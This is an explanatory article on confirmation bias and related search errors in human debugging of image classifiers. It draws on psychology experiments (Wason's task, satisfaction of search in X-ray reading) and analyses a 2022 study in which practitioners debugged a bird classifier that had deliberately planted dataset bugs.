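# Confirmation bias in human debugging of machine-learning models

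## What does debugging a machine-learning model involve, and what is confirmation bias?

Debugging a machine-learning model means finding where the model behaves incorrectly, working out why, and deciding what to change. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. For instance, engineers might give a training procedure thousands of labelled photographs, and the procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read or weigh evidence in ways that favour a hypothesis one already holds. It can affect debugging because debugging depends a lot on a person's judgement. Someone who looks at a few mistakes gets an idea of what is wrong, and that idea can influence which of several thousand other examples they open next.

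### Why reading the code does not help

In ordinary software, a programmer can step through the written rules and find the line where a value first goes wrong. A trained image model has no such line. Its code describes a long series of multiplications and additions, all of which work as intended even when the answer is wrong. The model's quality depends on the numbers that training produced, often millions of them, and usually no single number stands for "beak" or "cactus". Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni explain the difficulty similarly in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a 2021 survey of work on language-processing models, writing that the bug usually involves the training data and the learning process. An image model's code can therefore be correct while the fault is in its training photographs.

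Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), for example, deliberately built defects into a model for a study of practitioners, *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*. The model sorts photographs into ten species of bird. They started with a ResNet, a standard neural network for images, that had already been trained on the large photo collection ImageNet, and trained it further on bird photos. Every training photo of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no training photo of any other species did. For the pine grosbeak, they chose training photos that showed only red males, although the females are yellow.

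A failure is a difference between what a model does and what it should do, and a bug is the cause of a failure. If the model misidentifies a gila woodpecker on a fence because woodpeckers and cactuses always appeared together in its training set, the misidentification is the failure and the training set is the bug. Researchers often use "bug" more loosely. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni adopt a definition from Adebayo and colleagues (2020), in which a bug is a contamination in the learning or prediction pipeline that leads to wrong predictions or error-causing associations. They also note that some researchers use the word only for coding mistakes, while others use it for an especially damaging or inexplicable test error, which is a failure by the definition above.

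The cactus bug produces two kinds of failure. The model may mislabel a woodpecker when there is no cactus in the picture, which is an explicit failure that anyone can see by comparing outputs with labels. When there is a cactus, the model gives the right label because of the cactus. This is an implicit failure, a correct output based on the wrong features, and it can go unnoticed as long as the test photos resemble the training photos. Balayn and colleagues planted this kind of bug for the hooded merganser, a duck that the model recognises by the presence of water. They also planted a milder bug, in which the model identifies monk parakeets by the colour green alone, a relevant but limited feature.

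A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a describable property, such as female pine grosbeaks, birds photographed in snow, or pictures with a cactus. Slices matter because errors that have something in common offer a clue to their cause.

### Explanations, saliency maps and confusion matrices

A debugger cannot find an implicit failure from a model's outputs alone. They also need an explanation, which is any display of what the model's output depends on. A local explanation covers one input. For example, it might show that the model labelled a photo "gila woodpecker" because of the pixels that make up the cactus. A global explanation covers many inputs, and might show that the model relied on a cactus in 80 per cent of the photos it labelled "gila woodpecker".

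Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that local explanations take a lot of effort, because a person has to inspect them one example at a time, while global explanations of complex models rarely give enough detail in a form people can follow, so some bugs stay hidden. They suggest an approach between these two, which is to explain a group of predictions together, such as all the false positives for one class. This amounts to explaining a slice. As of 2021, they knew of no study that had tried this for debugging language models.

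A saliency map is a local explanation in the form of a picture, shown over or beside the photograph. It marks the pixels that most influenced the output, usually with brighter or warmer colours for stronger influence. The reader compares the marked region with the region that ought to matter. If the bright patch covers the cactus and the bird is dark, something is wrong even though the label is right. The map shows only where the influential pixels are, so a bright patch on a grosbeak's breast is consistent with a model that uses the breast's colour, texture or shape. Some of the marked pixels may also be noise.

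A confusion matrix is a table that counts a model's right and wrong answers for a whole test set. Each row usually stands for a true species and each column for a predicted one, though some tools swap them. Correct predictions fall on the diagonal, and every other cell counts one particular mix-up. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photos, 100 per species, and the model labels 70 of the pine grosbeaks correctly, 25 as American goldfinches (yellow birds) and 5 as other species. The goldfinch cell in the grosbeak row then holds 25 per cent of the grosbeaks but only 2.5 per cent of all photos. The display that Balayn and colleagues built prints both rates in each cell, and a reader who looks only at the smaller one could easily overlook that a quarter of the grosbeaks were mislabelled as goldfinches. The matrix cannot show implicit failures, in which the model gives the right answer for the wrong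 reason. If the model recognises a woodpecker by the cactus in the photo, the matrix still counts the prediction as correct.

### The debugging cycle

Software engineers debug in a loop, which Balayn and colleagues summarise in four steps: gather context and form a hypothesis, set up a way to test it, run the test, then either correct the hypothesis or apply a fix. For a trained model, it helps to divide the loop into slightly smaller steps.

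Debugging starts when the debugger notices a failure, such as the 25 pine grosbeaks that the model labelled as goldfinches. She opens a few of the photos, sees that the birds are yellow, and forms a hypothesis, a statement of where or why the model fails, such as "the model recognises pine grosbeaks by the colour red." She tests this on more examples. If she is right, the model should classify red males correctly, yellow females incorrectly, and a goldfinch that looks reddish in the light as a grosbeak. If the results support her hypothesis, she looks for the bug in the training data and finds that all the grosbeaks there are male. She proposes a correction, such as adding photos of females or splitting the species into two classes, and then looks for the next failure.

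This last step is difficult because no message appears when the list of failures is complete. The loop also doesn't always begin with a visible problem. Software engineers distinguish reactive debugging, which starts from a known failure, from proactive debugging, which starts without one. Implicit failures mostly call for proactive debugging.

People can use this loop to improve a model, at least in simple cases. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), who hired online workers to inspect explanations of ten predictions by a text classifier. The workers marked words that should not have influenced the predictions, and the researchers removed those words from the training data and retrained the model. The model did better on new text after each of three rounds. This result measures how much the model improved but does not include a count of the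 bugs the workers missed.

### Three things that go by the name of confirmation bias

In *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) uses the term broadly for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a belief, expectation or hypothesis one already has. He stresses that this selectivity is usually unwitting. An attorney who deliberately gathers only the evidence for her client is not showing the bias, and neither is a debugger who collects cactus photos to persuade a sceptical manager. Nickerson also stresses that people show the bias for hypotheses in which they have no stake. This matters for debugging because few people have much stake in whether a bird model prefers red.

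The term "confirmation bias" is broad, and this has long caused trouble. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, observed that investigators used it to mean different things, including giving too much weight to cases where two events coincide, discrediting evidence against one's hypothesis, and running tests that are unlikely to produce a contrary result. For debugging, it helps to separate three habits, because they cause harm at different points in the cycle and there is no reason to expect one remedy to fix all three.

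When testing a hypothesis, a debugger can go wrong by choosing only tests that cannot contradict it. Suppose she thinks the model fails on yellow female grosbeaks, when it actually fails on any bird whose colour differs from the training photos of its species. Every photo of a yellow female grosbeak she opens will be a failure, as she predicted. She could open fifty and grow surer each time, but none could reveal that her hypothesis was too narrow. To discover that, she would have to open a photo from outside that group, such as one of a monk parakeet that is not green. In Nickerson's simpler example, a person who has to discover the concept "small circle" guesses "small red circle" and examines only small red circles.

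Klayman and Ha call testing a hypothesis on cases where it predicts the effect will occur a "positive test strategy", and they argue that it often works well. If the debugger had guessed too broadly ("the model fails on all female birds"), she would have discovered her error with this strategy as soon as she opened a female that the model labelled correctly. Whether the strategy does harm depends on how the guess fits the truth, which the debugger does not know in advance.

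Reading ambiguous evidence as agreement does harm a little later, when the debugger interprets her results and names the bug. Nickerson explains the error with a ratio from probability theory. Write H for the hypothesis and D for an observation. How far D should move anyone's belief in H depends on

P(D | H) / P(D | not H),

the probability of seeing D if H is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if H is false. When the ratio is 1, the observation is worthless as evidence, however well it fits. Let H be "the model uses the red colour of the breast" and let D be a saliency map with a bright patch on the breast. A model that used the breast's shape would produce much the same map, so the ratio is close to 1 and belief should stay where it was. Compare a yellow female that the model gets wrong. If that outcome has a probability of 0.8 under the colour hypothesis and 0.2 otherwise (invented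 figures again), the ratio is 4, and a debugger who began at even odds should now be 80 per cent confident. People often attend only to the top half of the fraction, as Nickerson reports, and on the top half alone the map and the misclassified female may look equally persuasive. The practical cost is a correction aimed at the wrong cause.

Stopping after finding one answer is harmful because the search for the next failure should begin at that point. Nickerson notes that an incorrect hypothesis can be close enough to the truth to gain considerable support, which may inhibit further search for an alternative. He also reports Koehler's (1991) suggestion that taking a hypothesis as true, even temporarily, affects how a person sees the problem, how she interprets the evidence, and the direction and length of her search.

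This is the loosest fit of the three. A debugger who correctly traces the grosbeak errors to missing females and then stops has left the cactus problem unfixed, but she believes nothing false about grosbeaks and has not misread any evidence. Her stopping is confirmation bias only if she also held an unspoken hypothesis that nothing else was wrong with the model. She may have, or she may equally have decided that another afternoon of searching was not worth it.

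How far this carries over from psychology to machine learning is partly a guess. In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) considered people who read the if-then rules that some models produce. They expected an analyst with a prior idea to "cherry pick" the rules that agree with it, but said that this expectation came from psychological research and needed testing on machine-learning tasks.

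### Anchoring, haste and inexperience

Anchoring is a related bias in which a first value or impression shifts later judgements towards itself, even when the person has no hypothesis. For example, a colleague might tell a debugger that about 5 per cent of the errors come from odd backgrounds. If her own estimate, after looking, is closer to 5 per cent than it would otherwise have been, the remark has anchored her, even if the images she opened were a fair sample. Confirmation bias, by contrast, affects which images she opens and how she interprets them.

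In practice, biased choice of tests and biased reading of results occur together. Nickerson describes a primacy effect, in which early information carries more weight than later information, and adds that people often form an opinion early and then judge later information in its favour. The first few failures that a person debugging a model happens to open can create an impression, which then becomes a hypothesis to defend. An experimenter could partly separate the effects by fixing the set of images and varying only their order. Because participants would not choose any tests, test choice could not explain differences in their conclusions, but biased reading still could.

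Confirmation bias differs in principle from lack of time because it is systematic, and Kliegr and colleagues quote a definition of cognitive bias as a systematic error. A hurried debugger leaves gaps throughout the data, whereas a biased one leaves them where her hypothesis could have failed, and she may well spend an extra hour looking at more yellow grosbeaks. But haste may also be one of the causes of the bias. Some of the researchers whom Nickerson cites attribute the failure to think of alternatives to insufficient effort, and Kliegr and colleagues list interfaces that slow people down among the possible remedies. If a record shows only that someone looked at few images, it is impossible to tell from it whether she was biased or just short of time.

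Inexperience is easier to distinguish from confirmation bias when the person never forms a hypothesis. In the bird-classifier study, participants who were new to computer vision and found at most one bug did not know where to start or what kind of correction to consider. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to a lack of guidance.

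## Why would finding one failure keep someone from finding others?

A debugger who has found a real failure can miss the next one because she stops looking or keeps looking in the wrong place. Psychologists have studied both problems using number puzzles, X-rays and chess positions. None of the experiments below involved a machine-learning model, so they only suggest what might go wrong in debugging one.

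### Wason's number task

In the best-known experiment, reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule and asked them to discover it. Each student wrote down three numbers of their own, with a reason for choosing them, and Wason said whether the numbers followed the rule. Students could do this as often as they liked, and a record sheet kept all the earlier answers in front of them. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. Anyone who announced a wrong rule was told so and carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

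The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Most people who see 2, 4, 6 think of something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". A student with that guess tries 8, 10, 12 and then 99, 101, 103, and hears yes both times. She would keep hearing yes with more sets like these, because every set of numbers that goes up by two is also increasing. She can only discover her mistake by trying numbers that break her own rule, such as 1, 18, 23, and hearing that they fit too.

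Six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried an average of eight sets of numbers before announcing, compared with fewer than four for the 22. Eighteen of the 22 had kept their first idea, since the reason they gave for their first set was at least part of the rule they announced.

Students did not always drop a rule when Wason told them it was wrong. In more than half of the cases, the next set of numbers a student tried still fitted the rule he had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule twice in different words. One of them, who gave up after 45 minutes, first proposed that the middle number was the average of the outer two, and then that the third number was the second plus the gap between the first two, which is the same rule.

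Other students recovered quickly. Of the thirteen who announced exactly one wrong rule, ten got it right on their next attempt. Wason suggests that the repeated yeses had "blocked the notion that there might be any alternative" until he told them their rule was wrong. Someone debugging a model has no experimenter to reject a wrong explanation. A labelled test set can show her which predictions are wrong, but not that her explanation of them is incomplete.

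Wason designed the task so that confirming evidence would almost certainly mislead people. Its low success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the same habit does harm elsewhere. He also acknowledged that students used to number-series puzzles, which are supposed to have one right answer, may have assumed that only one rule could fit.

### What a test can and cannot expose

Klayman and Ha worked out when the habit is harmful and when it is sensible. Let H be the set of images on which the debugger expects the model to fail, and T the set on which it really fails. She is wrong about images in H but outside T, which the model gets right, and about images in T but outside H, where it fails unexpectedly. If she opens only images from H, she can discover that the model gets some of them right, but she will never find an unexpected failure, however many images she opens.

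In Wason's task, every case that fits the hypothesis (H) also fits the true rule (T), so tests drawn from H cannot contradict the hypothesis. When H is too broad and contains all of T, only tests drawn from H can contradict it. Usually H and T partly overlap, and tests from inside or outside H can contradict the hypothesis.

Advice to "look for disconfirming evidence" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean testing cases where one expects nothing to happen, or testing the cases most likely to prove one wrong, and Klayman and Ha show that these can pull in opposite directions. Write z+ for the chance that an image from H contradicts the hypothesis (the model gets it right), and z− for the chance that an image from outside H does (the model gets it wrong). The failures inside H are all the failures minus those outside it, and from this it follows that

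z+ = 1 − P(T)/P(H) + z− × (1 − P(H))/P(H),

where P(T) is the share of all images that fail and P(H) the share on which she expects failure. If her hypothesis is about the right size, so that P(H) = P(T), this shrinks to

z+ = z− × (1 − P(T))/P(T).

For a model that fails on 10 per cent of images, the multiplier is 9, so an image from inside H is nine times as likely to contradict her hypothesis as one from outside it. When failures are rare, she would have to check many images outside H to find an unexpected failure, whereas a decent hypothesis gives her a small set of images in which exceptions are easy to find.

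Positive testing is more efficient when failures make up less than half of the cases and the hypothesis predicts at least about as many failures as there are. If it predicts fewer, which kind of test is more efficient depends on the particular numbers. Such narrow hypotheses may be common in debugging, since a hypothesis based on the first few failures could easily cover only some of all the failures.

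The choice also depends on which mistake is worse. In Klayman and Ha's examples, a personnel director who worries most about hiring someone incompetent should check the people she judged competent, while a doctor facing a serious infectious disease should check the people who tested negative. Someone debugging a model that is about to go into use is often in the doctor's position. If she wrongly suspects a group of images, she wastes some time, but a failure she never finds reaches the users.

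### A worked example with 1,000 images

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 bird photos and the model gets 100 of them wrong (the figures are invented). In 80 of the photos the bird has atypical colouring for its species, and these hold 50 of the errors. Another 30 errors come from photos that lack the usual background, such as a woodpecker with no cactus, and 20 have other causes. The debugger has noticed a few oddly coloured birds among the errors, and her hypothesis is "the model fails on atypical colouring". She has time to open 20 more photos. What she learns depends on where she takes them from:

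| Where the 20 photos come from | Errors she can expect | Photos that contradict her hypothesis | Errors her hypothesis does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 80 with atypical colouring | 12.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| The other 920 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| The 100 known errors | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Most people would take the twenty photos from the 80, and they would find 12 or 13 errors, compared with about two in twenty photos from the whole test set. This looks like strong confirmation, and in a way it is, because the model fails on 62.5 per cent of the atypically coloured birds and only about 5 per cent of the rest. But the result doesn't show whether colour is the *only* problem. The other 50 errors are outside the 80, so she won't find them however many of those photos she opens. If she then adds better training photos and all 50 colour errors disappear, accuracy will rise from 90 to 95 per cent, and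 she will feel as though she has fixed the model.

Seven or eight of the 80 photos count against her hypothesis, because the model got them right despite the odd colouring. She might dismiss them as "not odd enough", or she might narrow her hypothesis to, say, yellow birds only. The narrower hypothesis would be more accurate, but it wouldn't bring her any closer to discovering the missing backgrounds.

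Opening photos at random from the other 920, the standard remedy, works badly here because she would find only one error on average. About one time in three she would find none, which could easily reassure her that there was nothing else to find.

Sampling from the list of known errors is much better. Klayman and Ha count this as positive testing too, since it means taking cases where the effect has occurred and checking whether the hypothesised condition is present. Half of the errors have nothing to do with atypical colouring, so the chance that 20 random ones would all be oddly coloured birds is less than one in a million. The sample does have to be random, because if she scrolls through the list and clicks on the birds that catch her eye, she may well end up back among the 80.

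This remedy only works for explicit failures, because implicit ones never appear in the list of errors.

### Why a vaguer hypothesis is worse

Suppose she had settled on "it goes by colour" instead. This hypothesis is harder to correct than the narrower one, though it sounds more cautious, because it doesn't predict which photos the model will get wrong. If the model misclassifies a yellow grosbeak, she can say the colour misled it, and if it classifies one correctly, she can say that perhaps that shade of yellow was distinctive enough. A woodpecker without its cactus fits too, because the photo has lost a large patch of green. She can attribute all 100 errors to colour, including the 50 that the narrower hypothesis would have left over, and conclude that she has explained everything.

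In terms of H and T, her H has no boundary. A broad H can still be tested if it has one. Suppose she had said "the model fails whenever the colours of the bird or the background are unusual", and that 400 photos met this description, including 80 of the errors. Twenty of those photos would contain about four errors and sixteen correct answers, and she would see at once that her hypothesis was too broad. Positive tests work best in this situation. They can't expose the problem with "It goes by colour", because no outcome counts against it.

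Positive testing leads people to search in the wrong place, perhaps for a long time, so it doesn't directly predict that someone debugging a model will stop early. It can lead to early stopping indirectly, by making people confident, as it did for the students who announced a wrong rule after three or four "yes" answers.

### Missed second targets in X-rays

In the 1960s, radiologists noticed that a reader who finds one abnormality in an image becomes more likely to miss another. They called this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that the first find satisfies the reader, who then stops looking. Psychologists now often say "subsequent search misses", a term that doesn't assume a cause. According to a review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, such misses may account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error.

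*Why we still miss breast cancers*, a mammography review from January 2026, includes a typical case. A 48-year-old woman had a lump in her right breast, the mammogram showed a mass, and a biopsy confirmed cancer. A later scan found a second tumour in her left breast. When radiologists went back to the original mammogram, they found a sign of it that was missed in the first reading. A single case can't show that the first tumour caused the miss, because the sign might have been too faint for anyone to notice.

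To find out, researchers need to compare the same image with and without the distraction. Berbaum and colleagues set the pattern in 1990, using X-rays that showed a real abnormality. They added an artificial nodule to copies of the X-rays and compared how well radiologists detected the real abnormality in each version. Since the images were otherwise identical, any drop in detection had to come from the nodule. Psychologists later found a similar drop when students searched for the letter T among shapes like the letter L, so the effect doesn't depend on medical training.

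Some early laboratory figures were too high because researchers counted only the two-target trials in which people found the easy target first. This excluded trials where the hard target happened to be easy to spot, yet researchers compared the rest with all the single-target trials. Adamo and colleagues report that correcting for this makes the effect smaller but does not eliminate it.

### Satisfied, primed or distracted?

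Researchers agree that people miss second targets after finding a first, but disagree about why. The disagreement matters for debugging because the three main explanations predict different behaviour.

If *satisfaction* is the cause, people stop searching too soon. If it is *perceptual set*, they keep searching, but finding one target primes them for similar ones, so they overlook any that look different. If it is *resource depletion*, they may look straight at the second target and still miss it because the first is using attention and working memory.

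Some good evidence supports perceptual set. In a simulated baggage check with nearly 100 possible targets, people missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first, and fewest when the two were identical, such as two pistols. But even then they missed some, which priming can't explain. The evidence for depletion is at least as good. People missed fewer second targets when the experimenters removed the first one from the screen after people found it. They also did worse when they looked at the second target within about half a second of the first, when attention is known to lapse.

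Eye-tracking seemed to count against the idea that people stop searching because they are satisfied with their first find. In one study of chest X-rays, radiologists had looked directly at about 90 per cent of the abnormalities they missed, so they mostly hadn't stopped searching before reaching them. With the simpler letter displays, people had looked directly at closer to half of the targets they missed.

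Reading times also suggested that radiologists do not stop searching once they find one abnormality. Berbaum and colleagues (1991) found that radiologists spent as long on X-rays with two abnormalities as on X-rays with one. A later study did find shorter readings, but its radiologists had a 30-second limit and ran out of time on more than 80 per cent of trials, so its result is hard to interpret. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a 2016 review, described the idea that radiologists stop early as "not, in fact, correct".

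That conclusion now looks premature. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Satisfaction of search* that total reading time includes the time people spend examining and reporting the first target, which can hide a shorter search afterwards. For example, in a 2013 study of chest CT scans, which show the body as a stack of slices, adding a nodule made readers spend 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on the others, so the total barely changed.

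In their own experiment, sixty people with no medical training looked for semi-transparent faces in photos of forests and jungles. Each scene held no face, one face or two, and some faces were much easier to see than others. Participants found the faint face 58 per cent of the time when it was alone, but 48 per cent of the time when the same scene also held an obvious one. They also gave up sooner after finding the obvious face. With reporting time subtracted, they searched for an average of 12.8 seconds when they found the obvious face but missed the faint one, compared with 16.5 seconds when they missed a faint face that was alone.

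A first find led to fewer extra misses among people who kept searching longer afterward. The correlation is modest (r = −0.32, about a tenth of the variation between people) and doesn't prove that stopping early caused the misses.

Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version of the experiment at a conference, and their detection of faint faces fell from 69 to 50 per cent when an obvious face was present. They too stopped searching sooner after finding one face. The sample was less than half the size the researchers had calculated they needed, and experience with X-rays may not help much with finding faces in a forest.

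Stopping sooner may also have been fairly sensible in this task, even though it led to misses. Going by the design, each of the 60 participants saw 36 scenes with an obvious face, 12 of which also held a faint one, and 24 scenes without an obvious face, 12 of which held a faint one. The chance of a faint face was therefore one in three after an obvious find and one in two otherwise. Participants who noticed this difference had a reason to move on sooner after finding an obvious face.

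Hollingworth and colleagues allow that perceptual set and depletion may contribute alongside satisfaction. Adamo and colleagues had earlier tried to combine the explanations by proposing that the first target becomes a template in working memory, where it draws attention towards similar things and uses up capacity until it fades. They describe this theory as largely untested.

The X-ray experiments are only loosely comparable to debugging. In them, both targets are in the same picture and the search takes half a minute, whereas a debugger has to find and explain failures scattered over thousands of pictures. The closest match is probably a single saliency map with two problems, such as a bright patch on the cactus and a fainter one on a photographer's watermark. A debugger who noticed the patch on the cactus might well miss the one on the watermark.

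### When a good idea blocks a better one

Psychologists call a related problem the Einstellung effect. The first solution that comes to mind, usually a familiar one, keeps a person from finding a better one.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested this on expert chess players in *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008). They set up positions with a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. The players found the familiar win and said they then looked for a quicker one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had.

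The players were trying to search widely and believed they were doing so, and an interviewer who relied on their word would have believed it too. They kept searching and weren't defending a theory. Wason's students may have made a similar mistake when they announced the same rule twice in different words, apparently thinking they had changed it.

A debugger who has decided that the model uses colour might, in the same way, look for other problems but find her eyes drawn to the bird's colour in every photo she opens. This is a prediction about where she looks, not when she stops. It is also an extrapolation from chess, where a player can see the whole position throughout. A debugger decides which photos to open, so her mental set could affect which ones she chooses, how she reads them, or both.

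### Testers who check that the code works

The evidence from software engineering is closer in subject to debugging, but there is less of it. Programmers write unit tests, short programs that run one piece of code on a chosen input and check the result. In *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, Mohanani, Salman and colleagues (2017) link confirmation bias to a common bad habit of writing unit tests to confirm that the code works instead of trying to make it fail.

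Suppose a programmer writes a function that calculates someone's age from a date of birth. She tests it on three ordinary birthdays, and it passes. She doesn't try 29 February, a future date or an empty field. Her hypothesis is that the function works, and she has chosen inputs for which she expects it to work. Like Wason's students, she could run many more tests of this kind and see them all pass, because the function fails only on inputs she hasn't tried.

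Mohanani and colleagues found 65 studies of cognitive bias in software engineering published between 1990 and 2016. Of these, 23 dealt with confirmation bias, more than with any other bias except anchoring. These counts reflect researchers' interest, but they don't measure how often testers show the bias or how many bugs they miss because of it.

A simpler explanation for some of these tests is that a programmer who tests her own code wants it to work. Mohanani and colleagues use a classification that puts confirmation bias among the "interest biases", which come from people's preferences and sympathies. Wason's students had no such stake in "goes up by two". So a programmer's friendly tests may have a motive that a debugger's narrow search lacks, and a remedy for one may not fix the other. For example, a colleague who takes over the testing has no stake in the code, but she can still get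 stuck on a hypothesis of her own.

### What each explanation predicts for a debugger

Take the debugger with 1,000 photos again, just after she has found her first few colour errors. If these mechanisms carry over to debugging, they predict rather different afternoons:

| Mechanism | When she stops | What she does until then |
|---|---|---|
| Positive testing | When she feels sure | Opens more of the 80 atypically coloured birds |
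| Satisfaction | Soon after the first find | Opens few further photos of any kind |
| Perceptual set | No earlier than usual | Notices failures that resemble the first and overlooks the rest |
| Resource depletion | No earlier than usual | Overlooks failures that are in front of her |
| Einstellung effect | No earlier than usual | Tries to look for other causes but keeps returning to colour |

A timestamped log of the photos she opened would be enough to identify a clear case of early stopping. It would be much less useful for distinguishing positive testing from the Einstellung effect, because both could produce a long list of oddly coloured birds. She is checking her idea about colour in positive testing, but thinks she has put it aside in the Einstellung effect. An experimenter would have to ask her during the session what she was looking for, and then compare her answer with the photos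 she opened.

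## What happened when practitioners debugged a bird classifier with explanations?

In a 2022 study, Balayn and colleagues watched 18 machine-learning practitioners debug the bird classifier, asked them to think aloud, and noted which parts of the interface each one opened and in what order. In one session they saw behaviour that they call confirmation bias, which they describe in two sentences. This is the most explicit report of the pattern in model debugging so far.

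### The task and the interface

Every participant read the same brief, in which a company wanted to help bird lovers identify the birds they see. An intern had built a classifier for this, but the internship had ended. The participant had to find out whether the company could use the model as it was and, if not, what to improve and how. According to the brief, the intern had collected the photos from the web with a search engine. This hinted at one of the bugs, because such photos may look quite different from those bird lovers would take.

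The researchers chose the test photos to control which bugs would show up as errors. Some test photos of gila woodpeckers had no cactus, so the cactus bug caused visible mistakes. The test photos of hooded mergansers resembled the training photos, so a participant could find the water bug only by looking at explanations of correct predictions.

The interface had five tabs, and the researchers told participants that they could use them in any order:

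| Tab | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | The model's accuracy and its mix-ups. Clicking on a mix-up opens the photos and explanations for both species, including the ones the model got right |
| Dashboard | Performance figures, photos, saliency maps and a search box on one page |
| Global explanations | A ranked list of features the model relies on, in words |
| Query | A search by feature and species, among right answers, wrong answers or both |
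| Wiki | Notes on which features an expert would and wouldn't use to recognise each species |

The global explanations came from a method called SECA. Crowd workers write down what they see in the bright patches of saliency maps, such as "cactus" or "red crown". The software then finds words, or combinations of words, that tend to go with a particular predicted species and scores each one. If the model used a cactus in 20 of 100 photos and classified 5 of those 20 correctly, "cactus" scores 20 per cent for frequency and 25 per cent for correctness.

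These explanations share a weakness of saliency maps. A worker may write "red crown" when the model is using the crown's shape, and someone who reads only the words has no reason to suspect the mistake.

### What the participants found

Sessions lasted an hour, including an exit interview and a questionnaire. Six participants had built at most one computer-vision model, five had less than four years' experience building them, and seven had more. Participants first explored the model on their own, then discussed four of its failures with the researchers. They scored 1 point for identifying a bug and a relevant correction, and 0.5 for describing the bug well without a relevant correction.

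The average score was 3.5 and the highest was 7. The researchers raised some failures themselves, and when participants were stuck, hearing how others had used the explanations was enough for them to continue. The scores don't separate the bugs people found alone from those they found after a hint, so it's hard to tell how much they would have missed without help.

Three of the most experienced participants identified fewer than two bugs each, and the researchers left them out of their plots. These three didn't want to look for bugs by examining the model's features. One cared only about "unknown unknowns", errors that a model makes with high confidence, which the interface wasn't built to find. There is a case for excluding these participants because they more or less declined the task, but they were three of the seven people in their group. Excluding them also makes Balayn and colleagues'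 finding that people with computer-vision experience generally found more bugs look stronger. If the average of 3.5 bugs excludes them too, which is unclear, the average for all 18 participants would be about 3.

Participants also disagreed about what was worth investigating. Some of the least experienced dismissed errors because they were rare. More experienced participants pointed out that an error might be rare only in this dataset and could still do harm. The rarest failure that came up was a single lesser goldfinch that the model had labelled as a hairy woodpecker. Only two participants, both highly experienced, could suggest a plausible cause. The others said they had no second example to compare it with.

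### One participant's colour theory

The participant in the confirmation-bias case looked at a few images and concluded that the model relied too much on colour for most species. They then looked at images of other species and took them as support for that conclusion. They didn't work out which colours and species were causing problems or look for other bugs.

The theory about colour was partly right, since the researchers had planted colour bugs in the pine grosbeak and the monk parakeet, and other participants noticed that many of the features in the global explanations were colours. But "colour" was too vague to be very useful. Five other participants proposed adding classes to the model, for example by separating the red male grosbeaks from the yellow females, which requires first noticing which grosbeaks the model misclassifies. Someone with a theory about colour would also have no reason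 to look for cactuses or water.

The participant's claim about most species was so vague that almost any saliency map would fit it, so looking at other species was a weak test. A better test would have been to use the query tab to search for correct predictions that depended on a feature such as the wing. Finding several for one species would have shown that the theory didn't hold for that species.

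"Confirmation bias" is the researchers' interpretation, and they don't report how many images the participant opened, what the participant said or how much time was left. Other explanations fit just as well:

- The participant may have run out of time. They had less than an hour with an unfamiliar interface, and some participants found the number of functions overwhelming at first.
- They may have thought they had finished. A model with a colour problem in most species clearly isn't ready for use, and that was the first thing the brief asked about.
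- The interface may have put the idea in their head, since so many of its textual explanations mention colours.

There was also no control group, so nobody knows whether the same person would have settled on colour without explanations. One case is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is. Even if the 18 participants had been a random sample and the researchers had checked every session against the same criteria, one case in 18 would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.1 to 27 per cent. The researchers report no such criteria, so they may not have counted milder cases.

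In their introduction, Balayn and colleagues make the slightly different claim that confirmation bias led people to identify *wrong* bugs. The colour theory is a poor example because the bug was real, but the participant described it too generally.

### Bugs that people missed for other reasons

Participants mostly used the confusion matrix to pick species with low accuracy or pairs with many mix-ups. They generally didn't think of implicit failures, where the model is right for a bad reason, until the researchers prompted them. Some found one by accident when they clicked on a mix-up and noticed, among the correct predictions displayed beside it, a saliency map that highlighted something irrelevant. People can overlook implicit failures without favouring any hypothesis, simply because they don't know such failures can occur.

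Some participants assumed that any feature behind a correct prediction was relevant and that any feature behind a wrong prediction was irrelevant. They reconsidered when the researchers warned them about this. That fits an honest mistake better than attachment to a theory, although people are probably unusually likely to heed a warning from a researcher in the room.

Others formed a hypothesis from very few images, never checked it, and proposed the wrong correction. The participant with the colour theory did check, but in a way that was unlikely to turn up a problem. Those who hadn't checked suggested themselves that the global explanations could have prevented their mistake. But global explanations could also mislead, because people sometimes picked out a striking feature that occurred in hardly any images. For example, if the model gets every photo with a red bottle wrong, the bottle looks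 important until one notices that there are only two such photos.

The expert notes helped people who opened them, but participants didn't open them consistently. Two participants worked out that the model was missing the difference in body colour between gila and hairy woodpeckers. They never opened the notes on the pine grosbeak or the American goldfinch, so they missed the hint that male and female grosbeaks have different colours. This omission is hard to attribute to confirmation bias, because they had no apparent hypothesis to protect.

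Only half of the participants used the query tab, even though it was the most direct way to test an idea, such as whether a suspect feature appeared only in the photos with a particular mix-up. Browsing was easier and more familiar. Whether someone used the tab doesn't in itself show whether they were biased, because people can also test a hypothesis by opening more saliency maps, and they can use the tab to search only for features they already suspect.

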